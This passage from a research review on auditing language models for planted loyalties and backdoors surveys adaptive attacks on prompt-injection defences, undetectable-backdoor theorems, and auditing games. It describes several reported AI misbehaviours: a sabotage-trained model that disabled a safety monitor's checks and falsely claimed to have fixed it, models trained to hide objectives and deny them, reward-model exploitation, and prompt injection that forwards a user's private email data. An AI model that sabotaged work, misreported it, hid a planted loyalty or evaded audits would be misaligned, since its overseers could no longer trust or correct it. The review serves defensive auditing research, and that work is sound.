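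- One defence trained the model on examples of attacks, and its authors had reported 2%. The adaptive attack reached 96%. Two other defences that used this approach failed every time.
- Four defences put a separate filter in front of or behind the model. Attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

The remaining two relied on keeping information from the attacker. An automated search succeeded against one of them 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it. Knowing the method helped, but most of the success came from being able to try an attack, see the result and try again. An insider who can rehearse an audit has a similar advantage.

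The original evaluations were misleading for reasons that earlier researchers would have recognised. Many papers tested their defences against a fixed list of prompts that had worked on older models. Others used a general-purpose automated attack, but gave it little computing power and did not adapt it to the defence. In this respect, Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defences worse than that of image defences a decade earlier.

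Language models also differ from image classifiers in a way that makes good testing harder. With images, a simple program that follows the gradient finds better attacks than any person could. With language models, people are still better. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, and on a selected set of cases the participants collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. (That is a success for the group as a whole. It doesn't mean that a typical participant could do it.)

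Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort and computing power it would take. A defence could have a 95% attack success rate under those conditions and still be too much trouble for most real attackers to break.

Google DeepMind reports something similar about Gemini, a widely used model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google runs continuously against successive versions of the model. In a typical scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise new emails, and one email from the attacker contains instructions to forward the user's private information. The attacker can't see that information or change the user's request, and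 has at most limited access to the model's internal scores.

Even so, small changes to an attack defeated many defences that had done well on Google's static tests. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack either. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. Google ran these tests on the model alone, without the other safeguards in its products, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed in practice. Half of the authors also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so this isn't independent confirmation, though a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's weaknesses.

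### Why static tests overstate protection

Let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and $S$ the much smaller set that the evaluators try. Let $s(a,x)=1$ if attack $a$ makes the model fail on input $x$, and 0 otherwise. The robustness that the evaluators measure is

$$R_S = 1-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in S}\, s(a,x)\Big],$$

and the real robustness, $R_A$, is the same expression with $A$ in place of $S$. Every attack in $S$ is also in $A$, so $R_S$ can never be lower than $R_A$. An evaluation therefore gives only an upper limit on how robust a defence is. This is true of adaptive evaluations too, but they include attacks aimed at the particular defence, so the limit is usually much closer to the truth.

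The maximum in the formula matters because an attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Suppose one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. The model's accuracy is 50% against each attack separately, but reporting that figure as its robustness would be a mistake, because an attacker who can use both attacks reduces its accuracy to zero.

Running more static tests raises the chance of finding a failure only slowly. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. But an attacker doesn't choose at random and can use each failed attempt to decide where to look next. The attacker also needs only one success, while the defender has to rule out every possible attack.

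Results against a fixed set of attacks are also worse evidence than an ordinary small sample, because defenders use those attacks while building the defence. A team adjusts its defence until the chosen attacks fail, and then reports that they fail. The defence may have become more robust in general, or it may only be fitted to quirks of those particular attacks, as with the black borders in MNIST. Results on the original attacks can't show which of these happened.

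### What held up, and what it cost

Two of the nine defences in the 2018 study kept the robustness that their authors had claimed. Both used adversarial training, which means attacking the model throughout training and teaching it the correct answers to the attacks. Formally, training chooses the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

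where $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is. Ordinary training minimises the error on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the error after the attacker has done as much damage as the limit allows, so the developer has to deal with an adaptive attacker at every step.

On CIFAR-10, the stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy at the limit of 0.031, where an undefended classifier's accuracy is roughly zero. The other claimed 16% at half that limit, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this only to 15%. Both teams had tested their defences with strong attacks from the start, which may be why their claims held up.

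This robustness is limited. A model with 47% accuracy under attack is still wrong more than half the time. The protection mostly covers the kind of change used in training, and researchers have found the method hard to apply to ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Training also takes far more computation because every step includes an attack. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the model itself may also need to be much larger.

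Accuracy on ordinary inputs can also fall. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are rare and mistakes under attack do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have often found such losses, but report that with enough effort they made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They use "adversarial training" loosely to mean any training on adversarial data, and don't claim that it makes the model secure. Some of the language-model defences that failed in 2025 involved training the model on a collection of existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues think that developers have to keep searching for new attacks during training.

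A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer to a particular input. It gives a lower limit on robustness, whereas testing gives an upper one, and no future attack within the threat model can overturn it. In 2019, however, certified methods usually worked only on networks designed for them and could guarantee robustness only to small changes. The best uncertified defences appeared to be orders of magnitude more robust. The proofs also cover only the specific inputs that someone has checked. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that worst-case guarantees were still limited to small models in toy settings.

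### What static tests are still good for

Static evaluations accurately measure how a defence performs against the kind of attacker they simulate. In 2017, one of the detectors that failed against an attacker with perfect knowledge had caught 98.5% of adversarial examples on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about it. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, and recommend them as one part of a larger defence. Shi and colleagues likewise say that most AI security measures make attacks harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

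How useful such a defence is depends on who the attackers are. The defence with an attack success rate of 2% in static tests and 96% in adaptive ones would block about 97% of attacks if one attacker in a hundred adapted, but only 51% if half of them did. A company that faces thousands of opportunists might reasonably install it.

The share of attackers who adapt can grow, because once a skilled attacker has found an attack that works, others can copy it without understanding the defence. Shi and colleagues worry most about attacks that work in many settings, because someone can build one cheaply and use it on many people at once. Tramèr and colleagues give little weight to results from static attacks as evidence of security, writing that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard."

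A static test is informative about how well a loyalty audit would catch an outsider who plants text in public training data without knowing how the developer will check the model, or a careless employee who never looks at the audit. These are real threats, and a low-effort audit that catches them is worth running. The test is much less informative about an insider who knows how the audit works. If an audit catches 95% of models whose makers weren't trying to evade it, it would catch at most 95% of the models such an insider tampered with. The real rate could be close to 95% or close to zero, and more tests of the same kind won't narrow the range.

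## Does the same pattern hold for behaviour trained into a model?

The pattern holds only in part. Researchers have designed backdoors that get past published detectors, much as they designed images that got past published defences. But someone planting a backdoor works under constraints that someone altering an image doesn't face, and the mathematical results include guarantees for defenders as well as attackers.

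### Who moves last

A developer who defends a classifier against adversarial examples has to commit to a defence before the attacker studies it and looks for an image that gets through. With a planted loyalty, the implanter commits first. The model's weights are already fixed when the auditors examine it, so they can use a test that the implanter never prepared for.

That advantage disappears if the implanter can predict the test. Let $d(w,a)$ be the probability that audit $a$ catches a loyal model with weights $w$. If the implanter knows the audit before training, the auditors can expect at most

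$$\max_a \min_w d(w,a),$$

because the implanter will choose the weights that the audit is least likely to catch. If the auditors choose after the weights are fixed, and choose as well as possible, they get

$$\min_w \max_a d(w,a),$$

which is never smaller. Suppose there are two audits and two ways of building the loyal model, and each audit catches one build 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An implanter who knows which audit is coming faces a 10% chance of discovery. Against auditors who pick the right audit afterwards, the chance is 90%. Real auditors can't tell which build they have in front of them, so a single audit would do somewhere in between.

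They could also run both. Someone attacking a classifier needs only one image that works, but a model being audited has to pass every test. If ten independent tests each have a 20% chance of catching a loyal model, there is an 89% chance that at least one will catch it. Tests that share a blind spot add much less, though, and an implanter who knows all ten will try to build a model that passes them all.

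Failure also has worse consequences for the implanter. If an altered image doesn't fool a classifier, the attacker usually just tries another. If the planted loyalty is discovered, the implanter may lose their job or face prosecution, and the developer will recheck everything they worked on. But a failed rehearsal does the implanter little harm if nobody notices it.

Other differences favour the implanter. An image attacker may change each pixel only slightly, whereas an implanter can change any weight as long as the model remains useful. Someone testing an image classifier knows what each picture shows and can count the mistakes, but auditors have no record of how the model would have behaved without tampering.

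Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. A model with a broad loyalty might act differently when something suggests it is being tested. The auditors can choose their questions after the implanter has finished, but the model still responds after it has seen each question. White-box methods that read the weights avoid this problem, since inspecting the weights doesn't change them.

### What backdoor detectors look for

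Loyalty audits are new, but researchers were searching finished models for backdoors before 2020. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern, trained into a neural network, that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is present. Its example is a face-recognition system that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a particular symbol appears on or near the face. The paper mentions a rogue employee at the company that trains the model as one possible culprit. Unlike an adversarial example, a backdoor requires someone to alter the model first, and the same trigger then works on almost any input.

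Neural Cleanse exploits that last property. If one small sticker turns every image into "Bill Gates", then the model has an unusually short route from everywhere to that answer. The detector takes each possible answer in turn and computes the smallest change that would make the model give that answer for all inputs. Write $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ for the size of this change for answer $i$. If answer $t$ has a backdoor with a trigger of size $|T_t|$, then

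$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\ne t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

With ten possible answers this gives ten candidate triggers, and the detector flags any that is much smaller than the others.

The auditor needs only the finished model, some correctly labelled examples and enough computing power, and doesn't have to guess the trigger or see the training data. The search also produces an approximate copy of the trigger, which Wang and colleagues used to filter out suspicious inputs and repair the model. They also tried a simpler check, whether the model's mistakes lean towards one answer, but it consistently failed on one of their test models, a traffic sign classifier.

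Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker has left most of the possible answers without a backdoor and has chosen a small trigger that works on nearly every input. Wang and colleagues saw that an attacker might break these assumptions to avoid detection, so they tested some variants and adjusted the method. Even so, attackers who knew about Neural Cleanse later designed backdoors to evade it.

The record for behaviour trained into a model resembles that of defences against adversarial examples, but may be less one-sided. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) call it an unresolved game of cat and mouse in which neither side seems to have a clear upper hand. This is the impression of four theorists, who did not re-test a set of detectors as Tramèr and colleagues did for image defences.

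### Why a broad loyalty has no trigger to find

An evaded detector can at least be improved. For a broad loyalty, detectors of this type may be looking for something that isn't there. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* explains why. In an ordinary backdoor the attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour during training. In a broad loyalty the attacker chooses only a goal, such as advancing a company's interests, and the model works out what serves that goal in each situation. It might act in one conversation and not in a very similar one because the risk of discovery looks higher. There is no consistent link from a feature of the input to a harmful output, and so no short route for Neural Cleanse to measure. (Neural Cleanse also goes through a model's possible answers one by one, which isn't practical when the answer can be any piece of text.)

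A loyalty activated by a password is a mixed case. Searching for triggers still makes sense, but the auditor can't look for one particular output in response.

The post suggests that auditors look for the loyalty itself. The model has to represent its principal somehow and treat that principal's interests as special. It may also have to consider whether to act even in conversations where it does nothing, which might leave traces in its activations or written reasoning. The post describes these methods as somewhat aspirational. If a password triggers the loyalty, such traces may appear only after someone enters it.

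Auditors can also work through a list of plausible principals, which they can't do with arbitrary triggers. Each check takes more work, because a single output rarely proves favouritism, and false alarms add up. Suppose the test for each principal wrongly flags a clean model 1% of the time. Testing 25 principals gives a 22% chance of at least one false alarm, and testing 2,000 gives about 20.

One commenter on the post disagreed with its claim that a loyalty probably takes much more training data than a simple backdoor. The commenter argued that a large model already contains information about well-known organisations, their goals and how someone secretly loyal to them would behave, so only the disposition is new and the information about the principal isn't suspicious. The post's author accepted that the wording had been imprecise but still expected the disposition to be harder to train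 than a fixed response. Neither had experimental evidence on how much harder. If the commenter is right, auditors examining a model's internals have less to find, since a model without the loyalty would also contain everything except the disposition.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Whether better detectors could ever catch every backdoor is partly a mathematical question, and one answer came from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own data, but the company may have kept the ability to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

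Their definition of "undetectable" compares two models. One, $h$, comes from honest training, and the other, $\tilde h$, has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $T$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[T(h)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ is a security parameter, like the length of a cipher's key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other such fraction as $n$ grows. In other words, a test does almost no better than a coin toss at telling which model it has. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The result doesn't rule out a test with unlimited time.

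What they proved depends on what the tester can see:

- With query access, the tester can submit inputs and read the outputs. Any model can then have an undetectable backdoor, provided that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. No efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.
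- With full access, the tester also sees the weights and the training data. Here the proofs cover only certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose internal features are chosen at random and not learned. They assume that particular problems, one about lattices and another about finding hidden structure in random graphs, are hard for any efficient algorithm.

The query-access result applies to models of any kind, but Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the mechanism in that case from auditors who can read the weights. Such auditors might see that something was there without being able to trigger it, and that would be enough for a developer to refuse to release the model.

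The full-access result is stronger but narrower, because it covers models built differently from large language models. Developers of large language models start from random weights and adjust all of them over a long training run. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor this strong could survive such training.

They also examined what a defender could do without detecting anything. A trainer could prove that they ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Such a proof is expensive, and it suits a client who is only buying computing power. An insider at an AI company supplies expertise, and there may be no prescribed algorithm to check against.

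Another defence adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. It works if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes and the correct answers vary smoothly between similar inputs. If the implanter knows the noise level, its guarantee can fail. Keeping the level secret would be weak protection by Kerckhoffs's standard, because too much noise makes the model useless and the implanter can guess roughly where that limit lies.

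### The trigger as the implanter's key

A backdoor can itself satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. The method can be public as long as the trigger stays secret, which leaves auditors like codebreakers who know the system but not the key. If the trigger is 16 random letters, there are $26^{16}$, or about $4\times10^{22}$, possibilities. Auditors who tried a million a second would need more than a billion years to try them all. Knowing that a model may have a trigger therefore does little to help auditors guess it.

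Kerckhoffs wanted a key that could be changed, but the implanter can't change the trigger once the weights are fixed. If the trigger leaks, the developer can test the model with it. Someone also has to enter it into the deployed model for it to have any effect, and the developer's logs may record that conversation. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* notes that audits during deployment help for this reason. In the full-access constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, anyone who sees one triggered input can make others, but in their query-access construction they can't, however many examples they see.

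How well the key protects the implanter also depends on how it got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a preprint, considers backdoors that enter only through the answers in poisoned training examples. The verifier is the hidden rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches the model the verifier, a defender who has as many examples can run the same training procedure and get a copy. If the verifier is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's own training won't learn it either.

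Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easily learned verifier that depended on a secret known only to the attacker, the models recognised new triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction did so with 85 to 93%. With a verifier designed to be hard to learn, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. For three published backdoor attacks, average accuracy ranged from 79 to 90% for the attacker and from 80 to 88% for the defender.

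The defender in this result has full access, knows the training procedure, and holds labelled examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Auditors before a release usually have no such examples. Kaneko also tried getting them from the backdoored model with an existing trigger-finding tool. This worked as well as the true labels when the trigger was one or two pieces of text, but mostly failed within 10,000 examples when it was ten. The tool also had to be given the backdoor's output, which auditors looking for a loyalty wouldn't know. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, which is a reason for developers to restrict who can write to the weights as strictly as who can add training data.

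### When a defence is possible

The 2022 theorems concern a tester who has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor without knowing what might set it off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, make the problem easier by showing the defender one particular input and asking whether it triggers a backdoor. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
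2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

This is an adaptive evaluation in the strictest sense because the attacker knows the method. Step 2 protects the defender. Christiano and colleagues argue that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

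If the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. With a VC dimension of one million, the defender does well only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in a million. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch here, which may seem odd. The defender draws ordinary inputs, records the model's answers to them, and uses these to predict what a normal function would answer on the suspicious input. They repeat this and take a majority vote. If the model's actual answer differs from the vote, they reject the input. The rarer the backdoor, the less likely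 it is to contaminate the sample.

That method is too slow in general. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse does not hold by constructing a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. In one version, programs can consult a shared random function. In the other, they look up answers in a fixed random table whose size grows exponentially with the length of the input. They only conjecture that there is an example whose functions an ordinary computer could evaluate quickly. They also show that defence can be faster than learning. Decision trees reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and for trees of moderate size the defender only has to check whether the input took an unusually long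 path.

Very general classes, such as all logical circuits of moderate size, are not efficiently defendable. These circuits can express roughly any program that runs in a reasonable time. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. But a trained network may be hard to read in a looser sense, and an implanter might deliberately make it harder to read.

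### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If planted behaviour can be impossible to detect, a defender might remove any that is there without looking for it. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues compared this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user draws a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. For $7+5$ modulo 100 with $u=62$, the questions are $7+62=69$, $5-62=43$ and $69+43=12$. Each question looks random, so it doesn't matter if the program is always wrong about $7+5$ itself. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and if the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes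 the most common result, the chance of error becomes tiny.

This defence meets Kerckhoffs's principle because the implanter can know the whole procedure in advance. Only the random numbers have to be unpredictable, and the defender draws them after the model is finished.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for machine-learning models, using only query access and assuming nothing about how the model was built. The model must be accurate on average, which is easy to check, and the task must have a simple structure, such as correct answers that nearly follow a linear formula or a polynomial. For nearly linear tasks with $n$ input variables, training a replacement from scratch takes on the order of $n$ labelled examples, while the defence needs no labelled examples and makes a number of queries that doesn't grow with $n$. But the defence can multiply the model's ordinary errors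 by about $n$. An improved version reduces this factor if the noise in the correct answers is harmless. They call the evidence preliminary and ask whether the defence would also work for broader families of real-world tasks.

### What this means for broad loyalties

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the task but not the trigger. The defence depends on that restriction, and someone who plants a password breaks it by choosing the trigger. In the 2024 removal results, the attacker may choose the input but not the task. Applying those results to a task like giving honest advice or writing good code would require describing it as something close to a polynomial, and nobody knows how to do that.

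Christiano and colleagues and Kaneko also assume that the backdoor makes a model give a wrong answer or a known output on a definite set of inputs. A broadly loyal model might instead recommend its principal's products slightly more often across thousands of conversations. Each recommendation could be reasonable, and there is no single correct answer to compare it with. The share of affected conversations might also be large, in which case a voting defence that learns from the model's own answers would learn the favouritism too.

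The impossibility results don't carry over easily either. The backdoors that no efficient tester can find through queries depend on inputs that nobody could produce without the key. A broad loyalty without a password has no key, and it has to act on conversations that come up in ordinary use. If it did so once in 10,000 conversations, and the model treated tests like real use, auditors who ran 30,000 realistic conversations would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance, though they would still have to recognise it. The implanter's protection would come from the subtlety of the behaviour and the model's ability to tell tests from real use. No theorem here establishes how strong either can be.

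The theorems imply that, if one-way functions exist, a developer can't truthfully say that an audit based only on queries would catch every possible planted behaviour. It can make that claim only about a specified type of loyalty.

Christiano and colleagues suggest giving the defender more information about how the model was made. In their hardest case, a defender who had the secret used to build the backdoored function could easily spot the trigger. They had in mind deceptive alignment, in which ordinary training accidentally produces a model that cooperates only while it appears to be in training. In that case, the developer has the whole training record. With a planted loyalty, an informed insider may have written part of that record.

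## How have loyalty audits performed, and what did the implanter know?

Researchers have run only a few auditing games and similar exercises on language models. In one exercise the auditors identified every model correctly, and in another they identified one of five. Some teams planted sabotage, a habit of gaming the training process, or deliberate underperformance on tests instead of a loyalty. The results depended heavily on how much the auditors already knew and on whether the implanter had prepared the model for an audit.

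### Saboteurs that nobody taught to hide

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They used five variants of an internal Claude model. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. The company's version of Petri, the automated auditing agent, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

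He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Some of the evidence was blatant. When an engineer asked one model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, the model made the monitor's checks return nothing and reported that it had fixed the problem.

The automated agent did much worse alone, and its summary and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts when it judged them individually, but they were obscured when it summarised and averaged them with thousands of others, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs, which had learned from examples of subtler sabotage, by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

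The implanters worked for the same company as the auditor, but they didn't train the models to evade the audit or conceal anything. Treutlein and colleagues consider this the main limitation. The audit was also easier because the auditor knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and the saboteurs sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. But the benign models made it harder, because they misbehaved more than the company's released models do. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones, the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. The exercise is good evidence that the audit catches a model that misbehaves openly, at least when a person reads the transcripts.

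### A narrow loyalty, and auditors who know more or less

The study closest to the problem of secret loyalties is the one by Lamerton and Roger, whose small models served a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help that politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. Lamerton and Roger then varied what the auditor knew:

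1. The auditor knows that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that a model can be secretly loyal to someone.
3. The auditor knows what level 2 includes and what kind of conversation activates the loyalty, but not whom it serves.
4. The auditor knows what level 2 includes and who the principal is, but not what activates the loyalty.
5. The auditor knows both the principal and the activating conditions.

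The auditors used five techniques with fixed prompts. In one, they asked the model about its loyalty. In two others, called prefills, they wrote the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. In the fourth, they gave the model plain text to complete, without conversation formatting. In the fifth, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level, for a total of 150.

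The table shows the share of those 150 answers that revealed the loyalty. Model size is in billions of parameters, or weights.

| Auditor's level | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

At level 4, the best result for any single technique was 17% (5 of 30 answers), from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Many other techniques found nothing.

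These rates are per answer, and an auditor can ask as often as they like. At level 4, all three models revealed the loyalty at least five times in 150 answers, but Lamerton and Roger knew what the loyalty was and could check each answer against it. A real auditor would have to work out which answers were true and which the model had invented to satisfy a leading question. Even an AI judge that was told the loyalty often made mistakes, and only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged were genuine disclosures.

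The zeros also need careful reading, because an answer counted as a detection only if it named the politician, the activating conditions and the behaviour. A vague hint that something was wrong didn't count. Zero out of 150 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Still, it is a poor result for an auditor who already knows that secret loyalties exist and is looking for one.

The failure at level 3 is the most surprising, since this auditor knows which situations bring out the loyalty. The auditor probably fails because knowing the situation helps little without knowing the politician. In separate tests, the three models showed the loyalty in at most one of 100 conversations that had the right kind of user but the wrong politician. An auditor who stages the right conversation about the wrong politician would therefore almost always see an ordinary refusal.

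Petri did no better at the first three levels. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level, and its scores for the trained models stayed close to those for untrained ones up to level 4. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits for the three model sizes. But they also found loyal-looking behaviour in untrained models, including 70% of audits of the smallest, compared with 40% for its trained version. An auditor who knows everything about a suspected loyalty can write conversations so leading that a weak model goes along with them even if it has no such loyalty.

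Comparing the suspect with similar people helps with this. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. Three of Petri's four scores were higher for the real principal. With the fixed prompts, 18% of answers showed loyalty to the real principal, compared with 4 to 8% for the others. The same comparison with Petri at level 4 showed no meaningful difference.

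An auditor who doesn't know the principal or the conditions could try every combination of the two. Lamerton and Roger think this would take too much computing even for a moderately long list, but that may be too pessimistic for a large developer. Running 20 audits on each combination of 25 suspects and ten possible conditions would take 5,000 audits, fewer than some academic studies have run. With 2,000 suspects, it would take 400,000. Listing the conditions is probably harder, because the auditor has to think of the right one before testing it.

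### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They mixed the planted conversations into ordinary ones in three proportions, and the loyalty took hold each time. For each mixture, an AI monitor read 100 random conversations and rated how concerning each was from 1 to 5. Lamerton and Roger then checked how many of the conversations rated 5 were planted.

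| Planted share of the data | Planted conversations expected in 100 | Rated 5 | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The monitor gave two false alarms each time. Its precision fell because there were fewer planted conversations to find, and it did not clearly get worse at recognising them. The same black-box techniques found almost nothing in these models at level 4, and no technique drew more than one revealing answer in 30.

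The counts are too small to give a reliable rate, but they suggest how monitoring would work on a larger scale. If the monitor kept finding about 40% of planted conversations and wrongly flagging 2% of ordinary ones, and only one conversation in 1,000 were planted, someone would have to read roughly 50 flagged conversations to find each planted one. That is tedious but feasible, and one find would justify a full investigation.

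The planted conversations were also unusually easy to spot because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Training examples for a loyalty that tilted product recommendations or policy advice would look much more ordinary.

Lamerton and Roger trained their models to keep the loyalty narrow, but they don't describe training them to evade the audits or disguising the planted data from the monitor. The black-box audits failed even without such training, and an informed insider could do at least as well by building the same model, so the audits would fail against that insider too. The monitor's success doesn't show that it would catch an insider who tried to get past it, because nobody had tried. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to evade monitoring of the data.

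### Models trained not to confess

Some teams have taken one step towards an adaptive implanter by teaching the model to keep its secret when someone asks. Marks and colleagues did this in the game described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model's hidden objective was to get high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, which are AI systems that stand in for human raters and score a model's answers during training. The implanters made up 52 such flaws, including one that gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model would put chocolate in sushi. The implanters also trained the model never to admit its objective.

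Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the implanters had trained it. After some open-ended exploration, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Their access to the model and its training data varied. The three teams that could examine a representative sample of the data found the cause, but the fourth, which had no access to the data, did not.

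The successful teams found a small part of the training data that described the flaws. On the quickest team, one researcher did this in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The researcher searched for features related to worrying behaviour in AI systems. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same phrase worked equally well. The autoencoder was more useful for investigating the chocolate recipe. Searching the data for the recipe returned only more recipes, but some of the features active when the model wrote it were about reward models.

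Training the model to deny its motive also left a gap, because the implanters had prepared it only for questions put to the assistant. The model did not reveal the motive when asked directly, but when the auditors had it write the user's lines too, those lines sometimes asked about what the auditors were looking for. The implanters had also left data in the training set that explained the whole objective. Anthropic cautions that auditors can't expect such data in real cases, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

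*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another resembled a loyalty, in that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Most of the others, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful, did not involve a principal.

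Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two kinds of training against confession. Before that training, the models admitted their behaviour in about 9% of test prompts with one planting method and 51% with the other. After the more effective kind of training, the team reported rates of about 1% and 2%. They later found an error in the training data for some of these models, retrained them and repeated the experiments. The results below come from the corrected models.

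The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to the model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. It finished by submitting ten guesses, and an AI judge counted the run as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, which comes to more than 11,000 investigations. These were the average success rates:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
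|---|---|
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes many texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that gets the model to write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes many prefills | 51.6% |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus any of the same three techniques without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
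| Conversation, plus a white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

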